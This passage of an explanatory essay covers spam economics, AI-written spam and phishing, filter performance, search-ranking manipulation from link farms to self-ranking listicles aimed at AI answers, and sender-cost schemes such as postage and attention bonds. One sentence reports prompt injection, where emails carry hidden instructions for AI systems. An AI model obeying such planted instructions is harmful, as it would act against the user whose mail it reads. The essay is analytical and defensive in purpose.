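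| 2017 | 56% | 1.3 | Bisson |
| 2024 | 47% | 0.9 | Kaspersky |
| 2025 | 45% | 0.8 | Kaspersky |

The 2010 figure comes from a different source, so the drop between the first two rows may be partly a change of method. The share also depends on how spam is defined. Hornetsecurity, another security company, counted 36.9% of business email as unwanted in 2024, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Nearly half a billion emails to businesses contain malicious content*. Shares can also fall when servers refuse more connections, because a company may never count the emails its server refused.

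The ratio of spam to other email has fallen by a factor of about nine while filters improved. This doesn't necessarily contradict Plice, Pavlov and Melville, because they predicted a rise in total spam, and people now send far more ordinary email than in 2010. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam emails a day in 2008. AntiSpamEngine's *Spam Statistics*, a vendor's compilation, gives about 160 billion for 2023 and 145 billion for 2024, though the second number is simply 40% of an estimate of all email. If these figures are anywhere near right, total spam has grown modestly in 15 years.

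Botnet takedowns and pressure on spammers' banks also held down the volume of spam, so nobody can say how much there would have been with worse filters. The figures support the more cautious half of the argument, that better filters protected readers without driving spammers out of business.

Plice, Pavlov and Melville also complain that spammers can easily find out what a filter blocks by using a few test accounts. They suggest that providers deceive spammers by creating huge numbers of fake mailboxes that accept spam and even reply to it, so that spammers would have to spend money finding the real customers. An LLM could now write such replies for a fraction of a cent each. But the provider would also have to hide its filtering results from honest senders, who need to know when their mail isn't arriving.

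### How much spam does AI write?

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, the estimate was 14%. They analyzed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

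Spam isn't labeled as AI-written or human-written, so the researchers tested their detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, assuming that people wrote nearly all of them. They counted any of these emails that a detector marked as AI-written as a false alarm and used the false alarms to calculate the error rate. All three detection methods showed a steady rise in AI-written spam after the release, and the headline figures come from the most precise one.

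A detector tuned to avoid flagging human text misses some AI text. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of human emails and catches 80% of AI-written ones. If it flags 51% of spam, the true AI share *a* satisfies 0.8*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*) = 0.51, so *a* is about 63%. These error rates are invented, but the example shows why the researchers called their estimate conservative.

The method may also overcount AI-written emails. People's own writing may have drifted toward AI style since 2022, which would produce false alarms that don't show up in the old emails. The method may count an email as AI-written even if an LLM only corrected the grammar. Most recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken, so the estimate may not hold elsewhere. The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps spam get past filters, the emails it helped most are missing.

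The 51% is plausible because spammers don't need a fresh LLM email for each recipient, which would have made bulk spam about 34 times as expensive. A thousand versions at $0.001 each cost $1, which adds almost nothing to the price of emailing ten million people. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows spam emails that look like rewordings of one another, as they would if senders were testing what gets past a filter and what people click. In 2008, Storm's templates varied the wording with lists of interchangeable phrases.

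AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but were no more urgent. Hao told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and remove errors. Asaf Cidon, a co-author, was not worried about spam as long as it stayed text, but expected cheap voice cloning to cause more trouble.

### Does AI wording get past filters?

In the word-counting example, spam is hardest to detect when each of its words is as common in wanted mail as in spam. All the ratios are then 1, so the text doesn't help the classifier tell whether the email is spam. An LLM can come close to this for a phishing email, because a fake request to reset a password is meant to read exactly like a real one. It can't do as well for an email selling pills, because the email has to tell the reader what is for sale.

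In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. Teesside University reports that Gmail let 86% of them through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo only 10%. But Yahoo also sent 58% to 66% of the harmless AI-written emails to the spam folder, so a phishing email was only about 1.5 times as likely as a harmless one to set off its filter. In the terms of the earlier table, a Yahoo spam flag was very weak evidence that an email was phishing. Yahoo may have been reacting to something that all the test emails had in common.

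A test with 63 emails also leaves out much of what filters use, such as signs of bulk sending and reports from users. The results are more representative of small, tailored attacks, like the university experiment in which the filter flagged one email out of 3,949.

Reports from 2026 focus more on senders and links than on wording. Răileanu and Luca blame redirects, plausible senders and familiar pretexts. Microsoft saw a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter, even as the use of QR codes declined. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, received reports of 81,710 phishing campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second (APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026)). These swings are too large to reflect a gradual spread of AI writing. Filters may cause some of them, because mail systems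 sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to the group.

### LLMs as filters

An LLM can weigh what an email asks for as well as the words it uses. Heiding and colleagues found that their AI-written phishing emails did as well as those written by human experts. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector on 381 emails. It classified 97.25% of them correctly and flagged no legitimate email as phishing.

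A filter that makes no errors in a small test may still have a serious error rate. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the true rate of blocking legitimate emails could plausibly be as high as 0.8% (a rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, someone who gets 50 wanted emails a day would lose one every two or three days.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarizes a test of a model trained only on older phishing and ordinary emails. The model scored 91% on 333 tailored phishing emails written by LLMs, using a measure that combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of alarms that were correct. LLM-written phishing evidently still resembles older phishing enough for a filter to recognize it.

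Ordinary spam is harder to detect than phishing. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) had LLMs sort phishing, spam and legitimate emails, including reworded versions. The models were good at recognizing phishing but had persistent trouble telling spam from legitimate mail. An email's text can show that the sender is trying to steal a password, but a discount on garden furniture is spam only if the recipient didn't ask for it, and even a better language model can't determine that without information about the recipient.

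Senders can also put instructions for AI systems in their emails, either hidden or in the open. Microsoft's filter caught almost 10,000 such emails in four weeks, according to Touil (2026) in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*.

### Cost, adaptation and lost mail

Spam filters are cheap to run. Looking up an address costs almost nothing, and Yahoo filtered out four in five emails this way before running more expensive checks. LLMs could make filtering expensive if providers used them on every email. Reading a 500-token email with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.004 at the price given earlier, or $73 a year for someone who gets 50 emails a day. That is over 700 times what Yahoo spent per user. Using the model only on the 1% of emails that cheaper checks can't settle would cost $0.73 a year, and small models cost far less.

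Filters need constant updating, because each check described here lost much of its value once spammers understood it. The pipeline has held up because a spammer has to beat all the checks at once. If a provider stopped updating its filters, its users' inboxes would presumably fill with spam within months. The AI evidence suggests that filters will depend less on the words in an email and more on the sender's record, the link and the recipient's own habits. Filters are weakest against small tailored campaigns, which generate few reports and may come from an account with a clean record.

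The worst failure of spam filters is lost mail, which is hard to measure. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of email reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026, so the share that missed the inbox doubled. Validity sells services to companies that send bulk email, which gives it a reason to stress the problem, and many recipients won't miss the marketing that disappeared. But tighter filtering can also catch small senders, who can't easily pay a company like Validity to find out whether their mail is arriving.

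## Search and recommendation rankings and the fight to manipulate them

A spam filter removes messages that have already arrived. In a pull channel such as web search, people see content only after they ask for it, and a ranking determines what they see. If a thousand websites publish guides to fixing a leaking tap tonight, someone who searches for one tomorrow will still see about ten results on the first page. The new guides take up the reader's time only if they rank high enough to be shown, but the search company has to fetch, store and judge them all.

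If each visitor brings a publisher two cents in advertising revenue, an article that cost $200 to write needs 10,000 visits to pay for itself. At the price given earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra writes a 1,000-word article for about five cents, so that article needs only three visits. A publisher can therefore break even on thousands of pages when only a few of them rank.

### Counting words, then counting links

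Early search engines ranked a page partly by how often it contained the words in the search, so publishers repeated those words until the text barely made sense, a practice called keyword stuffing. Some publishers hid the repetitions in white text on a white background, so that search engines would count them but visitors wouldn't see them. Google still bans both tricks in its spam policies.

In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, described PageRank, which scores a page by the links it gets from other pages. Publishers can't raise that score just by rewriting their own text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, explain the score as the share of time that a surfer who follows links at random would spend on a site. Multiplied by the number of pages, so that the average page scores 1, it is

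PR(p) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …]

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to page p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The surfer follows a link with probability *d*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from an important page with few other links adds the most to a page's score.

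In a web of four pages, a newspaper links to the town council and a plumber, the plumber links to the council, and the council links back to the newspaper. The fourth page, a pill shop, also links to the council, but no page links to the shop, so it scores only the 0.15 that every page gets from random jumps. The newspaper scores 1.49, which is split evenly between its two links, so the plumber scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.49/2 = 0.78.

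The shop's owner now builds a link farm, a group of fake pages that link to the shop. The shop links only to these pages, so none of its score passes to the council. Each fake page has a base score of 0.15, which circulates inside the farm and adds 0.46 to the shop's score. Ten fake pages raise the shop's score from 0.15 to 5.14, more than four times the council's.

Researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed a defense called TrustRank in 2004. It uses the same calculation, but the surfer can jump only to sites that people have vetted. If the vetters approve the newspaper, the fake pages start with no trust to pass on. The shop then needs a link from a page that already has some trust, so suppose the plumber sells it one.

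| Page | PageRank, no farm | PageRank, ten fake pages | Trust, ten fake pages | Trust, ten fake pages and a bought link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.49 | 1.16 | 1.81 | 1.24 |
| Council | 1.58 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| Plumber | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Pill shop | 0.15 | 5.14 | 0 | 0.80 |

The trust scores, including those of the fake pages, add up to four. The shop still overtakes the council with the bought link, because the farm keeps whatever trust comes in. But the size of the farm no longer matters, since one fake page would give the shop the same 0.80 as ten million would. Generating more pages for free therefore doesn't help the shop, which has to pay whatever a real site charges for a link.

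Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, but spammers act as if trust is the hardest thing to get. They buy links, break into other people's sites, and buy web addresses that used to belong to respectable owners. One example in Google's policies is casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

### From content farms to "scaled content abuse"

A site with good links can still be full of poor articles. In the late 2000s, companies called content farms commissioned huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. The best known, Demand Media, paid freelancers about $15 an article. At two cents of revenue per visit, an article would need 750 visits to earn that back.

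Google responded in February 2011 with an update called Panda, which lowered the rankings of whole sites that had a lot of thin or copied material. It noticeably changed the results of about 12% of American searches. The Penguin update, in April 2012, targeted sites with manipulative links and changed the results of about 3% of searches in English.

Because Penguin could demote a site for bad links, a business could buy such links and point them at a competitor. In 2016 Google began ignoring bad links in most cases, which largely removed the incentive for this sabotage. Google now warns site owners that cleaning up their links after a link spam update may not improve their ranking, because the update removed credit the links should never have given them.

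In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimized for search, had more affiliate links (which pay the site a commission on sales) and showed signs of poorer writing. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of those in the results did. Changes to the rankings reduced spam, but usually only for a short time. Review searches are among those where a high ranking earns the most, and the data predate Google's 2024 rules, so the findings describe one of the worst-affected parts of search at the time.

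Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, points out that once LLMs wrote fluently and a little human editing could disguise their work, nobody could reliably tell whether a page broke Google's rule against "automatically generated" content. Rijo describes a marketer, Jake Ward, who boasted in November 2023 of an "SEO heist" (SEO is search engine optimization). Ward had taken the list of pages on a spreadsheet tutorial site and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits, but by mid-December Causal's traffic had dropped to 190,000 visits, less than a third of its level in early October.

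At five cents each, 1,800 articles would cost $90 today. If a visit is worth two cents, 3.6 million visits would bring in $72,000. A startup may care if its site is later demoted, but a spammer using a throwaway address will have made the money long before then.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduces a new policy against scaled content abuse, which it defines as producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". The policy can therefore apply to pages written by people, and it allows useful pages written by an LLM. Google has never published how many pages count as too many. It expected the changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40% and later reported a 45% cut, but both figures depend on Google's own judgment of quality.

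On the same day, Google banned two ways of exploiting an established reputation, reusing expired web addresses and publishing unrelated pages on a respected site, such as a page about casinos on a medical site. Google is more lenient about the second practice in the European Economic Area, where the section with the outside content may have to rank on its own merits but avoids the penalty it would get elsewhere.

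### What the 2026 spam updates removed

Google's main defense against spam is SpamBrain, an AI system that it retrains from time to time. Google announces the larger improvements as spam updates. Its status dashboard lists one spam update for 2025 and four for 2026, on March 24, June 24, August 18 and September 24. The gaps between the 2026 updates shrank from 92 days to 55 and then 37.

Google doesn't say which sites it demotes. Its August spam update came without a list of targets or a new policy, according to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026). Outsiders have to infer which sites were demoted from changes in the rankings.

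*The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder* (Fernandez, 2026) reports data on 100,000 American search terms from the tracking company SE Ranking. Between August 17 and 22, 16.71% of the pages in the top ten fell out of the top 100, compared with 9.2% in a similar stretch of July. More than half of the August losses would therefore probably have happened without the update. The data don't identify the sites, so they can't show whether the extra losses fell on spam.

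In GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), Glenn Gabe, a consultant who helps sites recover from such updates, describes four unnamed sites that the update hurt.

| Site | What it published | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| A site on a sensitive topic, where bad advice can do real harm | Templated pages for many countries, padded with AI text | Its place in over 200,000 searches |
| An Amazon storefront | Product lists built from Amazon's data, with AI text at the bottom | Its place in over 14,000 searches |
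| A product information site | Over 1.5 million pages, about 85% of them templated, plus posts that look like the work of real users | Rankings across the whole site |
| A site in a risky trade | Over 250,000 pages that send visitors on to a worse site | Some or all of its ranking in nearly 25,000 searches |

Gabe mentions AI text on only two of the four sites. All four mass-produced their content, which fits the wording of the policy. But Gabe picked them from the sites that fell hardest, and each had several faults, so nobody can tell which fault SpamBrain reacted to.

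Even less is known about the September spam update. Google called it a normal update, yet it ran for 13 days and 16 hours, far longer than the year's other three. Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, notes that Google did not identify the affected sites or say how many searches were affected, so any account of what the update removed is guesswork.

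On November 10 Google began a core update, a broad change to how it ranks search results. The update took nearly two weeks, though Gabe (2026), in *Twas The Core Before Core*, saw most of the damage on the 13th and 14th. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compared it to Google's earlier Panda update and advised site owners to look for losses in templated folders and subdomains.

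### How much AI writes, and how much of it people see

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, using snapshots going back to 2019. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

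They spent much of their effort correcting for the mistakes of AI detectors. They had tuned their main detector to flag 1% of human-written test passages. On real pages from before 2022, when LLMs had written almost nothing on the web, it flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, probably because the detector was reacting to a site's template. It also missed more than a quarter of fully AI-written English text and nearly two thirds of AI text in other languages. The basic correction is the same as for AI-written spam, except that the false alarm rate now differs between groups of pages.

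Suppose the detector flags 40% of each group and catches 72% of AI text in both. The true share of AI text is then (0.40 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 53%, for English-only pages and 26% for mixed-language pages. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with two detectors for pages containing English and separate error rates by language, length and type of site. They think the remaining errors make their estimate too low.

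*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the SEO firm Graphite, gives a figure twice as high. Graphite found that AI had written most of the text in 49.9% of English articles published in the first quarter of 2026. The share has stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed less than 2% of the articles Graphite generated with LLMs as a test. Those test articles were unedited, and publishers who rewrite AI drafts would probably get past the detectors more often.

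The two estimates differ mainly because Visokay and colleagues count every existing page in all languages, including shop pages and articles from 2012, while Graphite counts new English articles. AI can write half of what is published this year even if people wrote most of what is already online. For English pages alone, the Visokay estimate rises to 33%.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* looked at articles in the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Only 14% were AI-written, compared with 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited.

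Google's results include articles of every age, so their 14% AI share is better compared with AI's share of all existing pages than with its 50% share of new articles. At the growth rate Visokay and colleagues report, about a fifth of English-only pages contained AI text by June 2025. The detector in the ranking study also had a false alarm rate of 4.2%, and correcting for that lowers the 14% to about 10%. The ranking therefore seems to halve AI's share, rather than cut it by the nearly three quarters that the 50% would imply. This estimate is rough because the count of pages includes human writing that AI had only edited.

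Graphite found that AI articles made up 7% of the articles in first place, and that human articles tended to rank higher when both appeared for the same search. This could happen even if Google doesn't recognize AI writing, because AI articles are newer and tend to sit on sites with few links. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group and 27.5% in the least connected. The poorly connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, who may well use AI to tidy up a page rather than to manipulate rankings.

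Music streaming shows the same gap between production and visibility. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they draw only 1% to 3% of streams. Part of the gap must come from Deezer labeling these tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations, though new tracks by unknown human musicians also compete with decades of familiar music. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays songs to collect royalties. If AI tracks drew 2% of streams and 85% of those were still fraudulent, people listening to AI tracks would account for only 0.3% of all streams.

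### Writing for the AI that answers

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the list of results, and chatbots such as ChatGPT search the web before they reply. A person who used to choose among ten links may read one answer that names three products. Being named in that answer is worth more than ranking tenth in a list, and publishers have begun writing pages for the AI to cite.

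A favorite method is the self-ranking list, in which a company publishes an article on, say, the best accounting software and puts its own product first. *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* (Ray) calls it one of the most common tactics of the past year. Lists already look like the answer to "what's the best?", which presumably makes them easy for an LLM to use. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites research in which lists made up 43.8% of 26,283 pages that ChatGPT cited.

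In January 2026, according to research that Indig summarizes, Google began demoting sites built on such lists, and several software companies lost between 29% and 49% of their search visibility within weeks. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. In October, Google's John Mueller advised against such cheap, quick tactics because the company's systems would eventually catch up with them (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). A month later, Google's marketing account told companies that their own content was making them invisible (Southern, 2026, *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*).

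Google's AI answers may also draw on a company's self-ranking list while discounting its claim to be the best. Lily Ray, a search consultant, checked 100 searches for business software and found that when the AI answer cited a company's self-ranking list, it left that company out of its recommendations 83% of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray suggests that the lists end up promoting the rivals they mention.

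The 83% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 30 products compete in a category and an answer names five, a product picked at random would also be left out 83% of the time. The result shows that ranking yourself first doesn't reliably win a recommendation, but not that it backfires. Ray also works with companies that Google has demoted and has a commercial interest in the subject.

List articles in general still rank well on Google. Indig collected results for 60,000 searches in August 2026 and found at least one list article in the top ten for 55.1% of them. Lists did best when people searched for ideas or the best of something. Almost half came from publishers instead of companies selling the products, which may be a sign that Google penalizes self-promotion. But the data cover a single 47-hour period, so they can't show whether rankings changed.

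*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) uses a paper from Cornell Tech to illustrate that the rule against manipulating AI answers is hard to enforce at its source. A page written to be cited can be accurate and useful, and the ordinary advice for getting cited, such as answering the question clearly, is also advice for writing well. But an AI answer can repeat a mistake that many mass-produced pages share.

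In theory, the contest may never settle down. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who want an AI to cite them. Each publisher's payoff is

share of citations − λ × distance from its original text

where λ is how much it minds straying from what it meant to write. Suppose two guides compete and the AI cites only the one closest to its answer. Each publisher edits its guide to be slightly closer than the other until the editing costs more than the citation is worth. One then gives up and goes back to its original text. The other can relax to a position just ahead of it, and the race begins again.

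The paper proves that some winner-takes-all games of this kind have no stable outcome. If the AI instead spreads citations among publishers according to how close they are, simulations usually reach a stable outcome, but only a narrow family of rules guarantees one. Some of the stable rules left publishers and users worse off overall than unstable ones did. A search company may keep changing its rules because the game has no stable outcome.

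### Honest sites that lose their place

Rankings take little human effort. A searcher looks at about ten results however many pages exist, and automated systems do most of the evaluation. Human reviewers check only some cases.

Google has adapted much as spam filters have, patching its ranking each time spammers find a way in, and it has had to do so more often this year. Penalties that arrive months late do little to deter someone who spent $90. The most durable part of the ranking has been its reliance on links from sites that people already trust, because spammers can't make those links in bulk.

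That reliance is also hard on newcomers. The shop in the four-page example sold pills, but a new bakery with no links would also have scored zero for trust. Its owner can't easily find out why nobody sees the site, and searchers won't notice that it's missing. I know of no count of honest sites that Google has wrongly demoted. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, says only that "there may be collateral damage". One of Gabe's four cases suggests how it happens. The site's genuine users lost their audience when its roughly 1.3 million templated pages lost theirs.

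Recovery takes months after the owner fixes the problem, if it comes at all, and a small business may not last that long. Google notifies owners penalized by a human reviewer and lets them appeal, but it doesn't tell them when SpamBrain demotes their sites. In Britain, rules that take effect in mid-December 2026 will require Google to warn site owners of significant ranking changes and let them give feedback, according to Gabe. The warnings will also help spammers, though spammers already watch the rankings closely.

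The bakery can also pay for an advertisement above the results. A site that human reviewers have removed from the rankings can't advertise there either, because since December 2024 Google has rejected ads that lead to such sites.

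## Raising the sender's cost: postage, deposits, payment blocks and verified identity

The bakery pays each time someone clicks on its advertisement, but it can email the whole town for almost nothing. Filters and rankings decide which messages people see without changing the cost of sending them. Another approach is to restore some of the cost that technology removed. A small charge on sending can help when people already leave messages unread. Senders might have to pay a fee, use computing time, put up a deposit, or prove an identity that is expensive to replace. They might also find it harder to collect money from customers.

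### A stamp for every email

Bulk spam earns so little per message that a tiny charge would end most of it. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Postage of a thousandth of a cent would have taken all of that revenue, while someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay about 18 cents a year.

Postage of a whole cent per email would be easier to bill for but would cost ordinary users much more. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, put the cost at $91 billion a year for legitimate email alone, based on 25 billion messages a day. That comes to about $158 for each of the 578 million people then using email.

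Even a one-cent stamp would hardly affect tailored messages. It would raise the break-even rate for the freelance designer's AI-written pitch from 0.10% to 0.12%. The stamp would have to cost about $5 to bring the rate back to 10%, where it was when each pitch took fifteen minutes to write.

### Paying in computer time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that senders spend computing time instead of money, after one of them came back from a short vacation to 241 messages. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each email. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve, be easy to check, and require no less work per email when solved in bulk.

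One of their puzzles is to find a square root in arithmetic that starts again from zero at some prime number. If the prime is 23, then 6 is a square root of 13, because 6 × 6 = 36, which is 13 more than 23. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, but finding it takes more, and the gap grows with the prime. For a prime of 1,024 binary digits, the known methods need about a thousand multiplications.

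The sender's computer derives the puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so each solution works for only one email. Recipients can exempt people they know. For wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, a trusted agent holds a secret shortcut to the solutions and charges a fee for using it. Dwork and Naor suggested that the fee could go to the recipients.

Adam Back proposed a similar scheme called Hashcash in 1997, without knowing about the earlier paper. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random (Back 2002, *Hashcash*). The sender's computer tries random endings on a text containing the recipient's address until the hash starts with enough zeros. In binary, each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient checks the result with a single calculation and keeps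 a list of used solutions so that nobody can reuse one.

Laurie and Clayton calculated how long the puzzles would have to take to cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, or 250 million emails a day. They assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, so to meet the target each computer could send only 250 emails a day. With 86,400 seconds in a day, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

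The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit was only four times normal use. Laurie and Clayton checked the limit against the outgoing mail of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Only 1.56% exceeded it in a day. But many people switch on their computers shortly before they write, which leaves little time to solve puzzles in advance, and 13% sent mail faster than the eleven or so emails an hour that the puzzles would allow.

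The puzzles would also do little to deter tailored messages. By Laurie and Clayton's figures, a computer cost about $1 a day to own and run, so 346 seconds of computing cost 0.4 cents. That would add less than a tenth to the 5.1 cents the designer's pitch already costs, and a spammer using other people's computers wouldn't pay it at all.

Back objected that senders should have to solve a puzzle only when they first contact someone. If a tenth of those 60 emails went to strangers, an honest user's computer would spend 35 minutes a day on puzzles instead of nearly six hours. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculation but thought it added many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested demanding puzzles only for mail that a filter finds suspicious. This would spare most honest senders,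 but those whose mail the filter misjudged would still have to solve puzzles.

Bitcoin later adopted the same kind of puzzle, and manufacturers now build chips that compute hashes far faster than any ordinary computer. A professional spammer could presumably buy similar chips, which would make the gap between spammers and everyone else wider than it was in 2004.

### A deposit the reader can keep

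*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond", a deposit that strangers put up before their message is delivered. The reader sets the amount and, after reading the message, returns the money or keeps it. People the reader already knows pay nothing.

A sender's average cost per message is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. With a 50-cent deposit, a sender who annoys 2% of readers pays an average of one cent and one who annoys 98% pays 49 cents, whereas both would pay the same for a stamp.

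Suppose that a message is worth anything from nothing to *S* to its sender, with every value equally likely, and costs *c*ₛ to send. It is worth *r* to the reader on average and takes *c*ᵣ in effort to read. If readers always keep the deposit, the amount that earns them the most is

*b* = ½ × [(*S* − *c*ₛ) − (*r* − *c*ᵣ)]

Readers should therefore ask for more when senders have more to gain, and less when the messages are more useful.

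For example, suppose messages are worth up to 10 cents to the sender, who can send them for free. Their value to the reader ranges evenly from −8 cents, for a scam, to 4 cents, averaging −2 cents. Reading one takes 2 cents' worth of time. The best deposit for the reader is then ½ × (10 + 4), or 7 cents. The table compares this deposit with three alternatives, in cents per message that somebody might want to send.

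| Arrangement | Messages sent | Reader's gain | Senders' gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100% | −4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect filter | 100%, with 17% delivered | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Deposit of 7 cents, always kept | 30% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Deposit of 4 cents, always kept | 60% | 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The deposit produces a higher total than a perfect filter because the filter blocks every message that isn't worth the reader's time, including many whose senders would have paid for that time. But readers who set their own price charge too much, as the last row shows. The total is highest when the deposit just covers the reader's average loss of 4 cents.

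The example assumes that a message's value to its sender is unrelated to its value to the reader, which isn't true of fraud. In the university experiment, about one in ten tailored phishing emails got a click. If one click in a hundred cost the victim $500, each email would earn the fraudster 50 cents, and losing a 7-cent deposit every time would hardly matter. Stopping this fraudster would take a deposit of more than 50 cents, and a more successful one could afford more.

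Readers can also abuse the scheme. Someone with no interest in boats could pose as a buyer to collect deposits from boat dealers. Loder and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect many readers to return deposits from senders they like, partly to show that they want to hear more and partly because a reputation for keeping every deposit would put off senders with little to gain.

Stamps, puzzles and deposits did not spread widely, probably because each is useful only once most people use it. An early adopter who demands a deposit misses mail from everyone whose software can't pay one, and a sender who offers a deposit gains nothing with readers who don't ask for one. Filters, by contrast, worked for anyone who installed them. Lecture notes for an MIT computer security course, also called *The Economics of Spam*, include the question of how everyone could be made to adopt a charge at once,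 but don't answer it.

People may also not want the work of managing deposits. In Loder and colleagues' model, a reader who hears from ten types of sender has eleven decisions to make, one about the size of the deposit and one for each type about how often to keep it. They cite a 2003 experiment with paid email, in which people sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully, but recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

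### Text messages came with a price

Mobile phone companies charged for texts from the start. When a text in the United States cost about $0.10, less than 1% of texts there were spam, compared with roughly 30% reported in China, where texting was much cheaper. At a profit of $50 per sale, a sender paying $0.10 per text has to sell to one recipient in 500 to break even, while an advertiser buying email spam needs to sell to only one in 500,000.

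The two countries differed in other ways too. According to the MIT notes, Chinese phone companies earned money from each spam text, so they had a reason to let the spam continue. About 55% of the spam came from special numbers that were meant for purposes such as contacting employees and were exempt from the normal daily limits.

Some Chinese spammers bypassed the phone companies by driving around with equipment that intercepted signals between phones and towers, collected the phone numbers and sent them up to 200,000 messages a day. The equipment cost about $1,600, which a spammer could earn back in a day, and the fine for getting caught was under $5,000. The profit works out at 0.8 cents per message, so having to pay ten cents per message would have made the business unprofitable. In the United States, unlimited texting plans later removed most of the per-message price for ordinary users.

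### Advertising slots have an owner

When AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, more advertisers compete for the same slots. Suppose a web page has one slot, and three shops would pay $5, $4 and $3 to show an advertisement a thousand times. In a simple auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, $4. If AI then cuts the cost of making an advertisement from $2,000 to $20, and two more shops join with bids of $6 and $4.50, the winner pays $5. Viewers still see one advertisement, and the extra dollar goes to the website.

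In email, the same two newcomers would have sent two more messages. But a website that earns more per slot has more reason to add slots, so auctions only partly limit clutter. Meta's average price per advertisement rose by 9% in 2025, while the number of advertisements it showed rose by 12%. People also spent more time on its apps and its targeting improved, so these figures can't show how much of either increase came from cheaper production.

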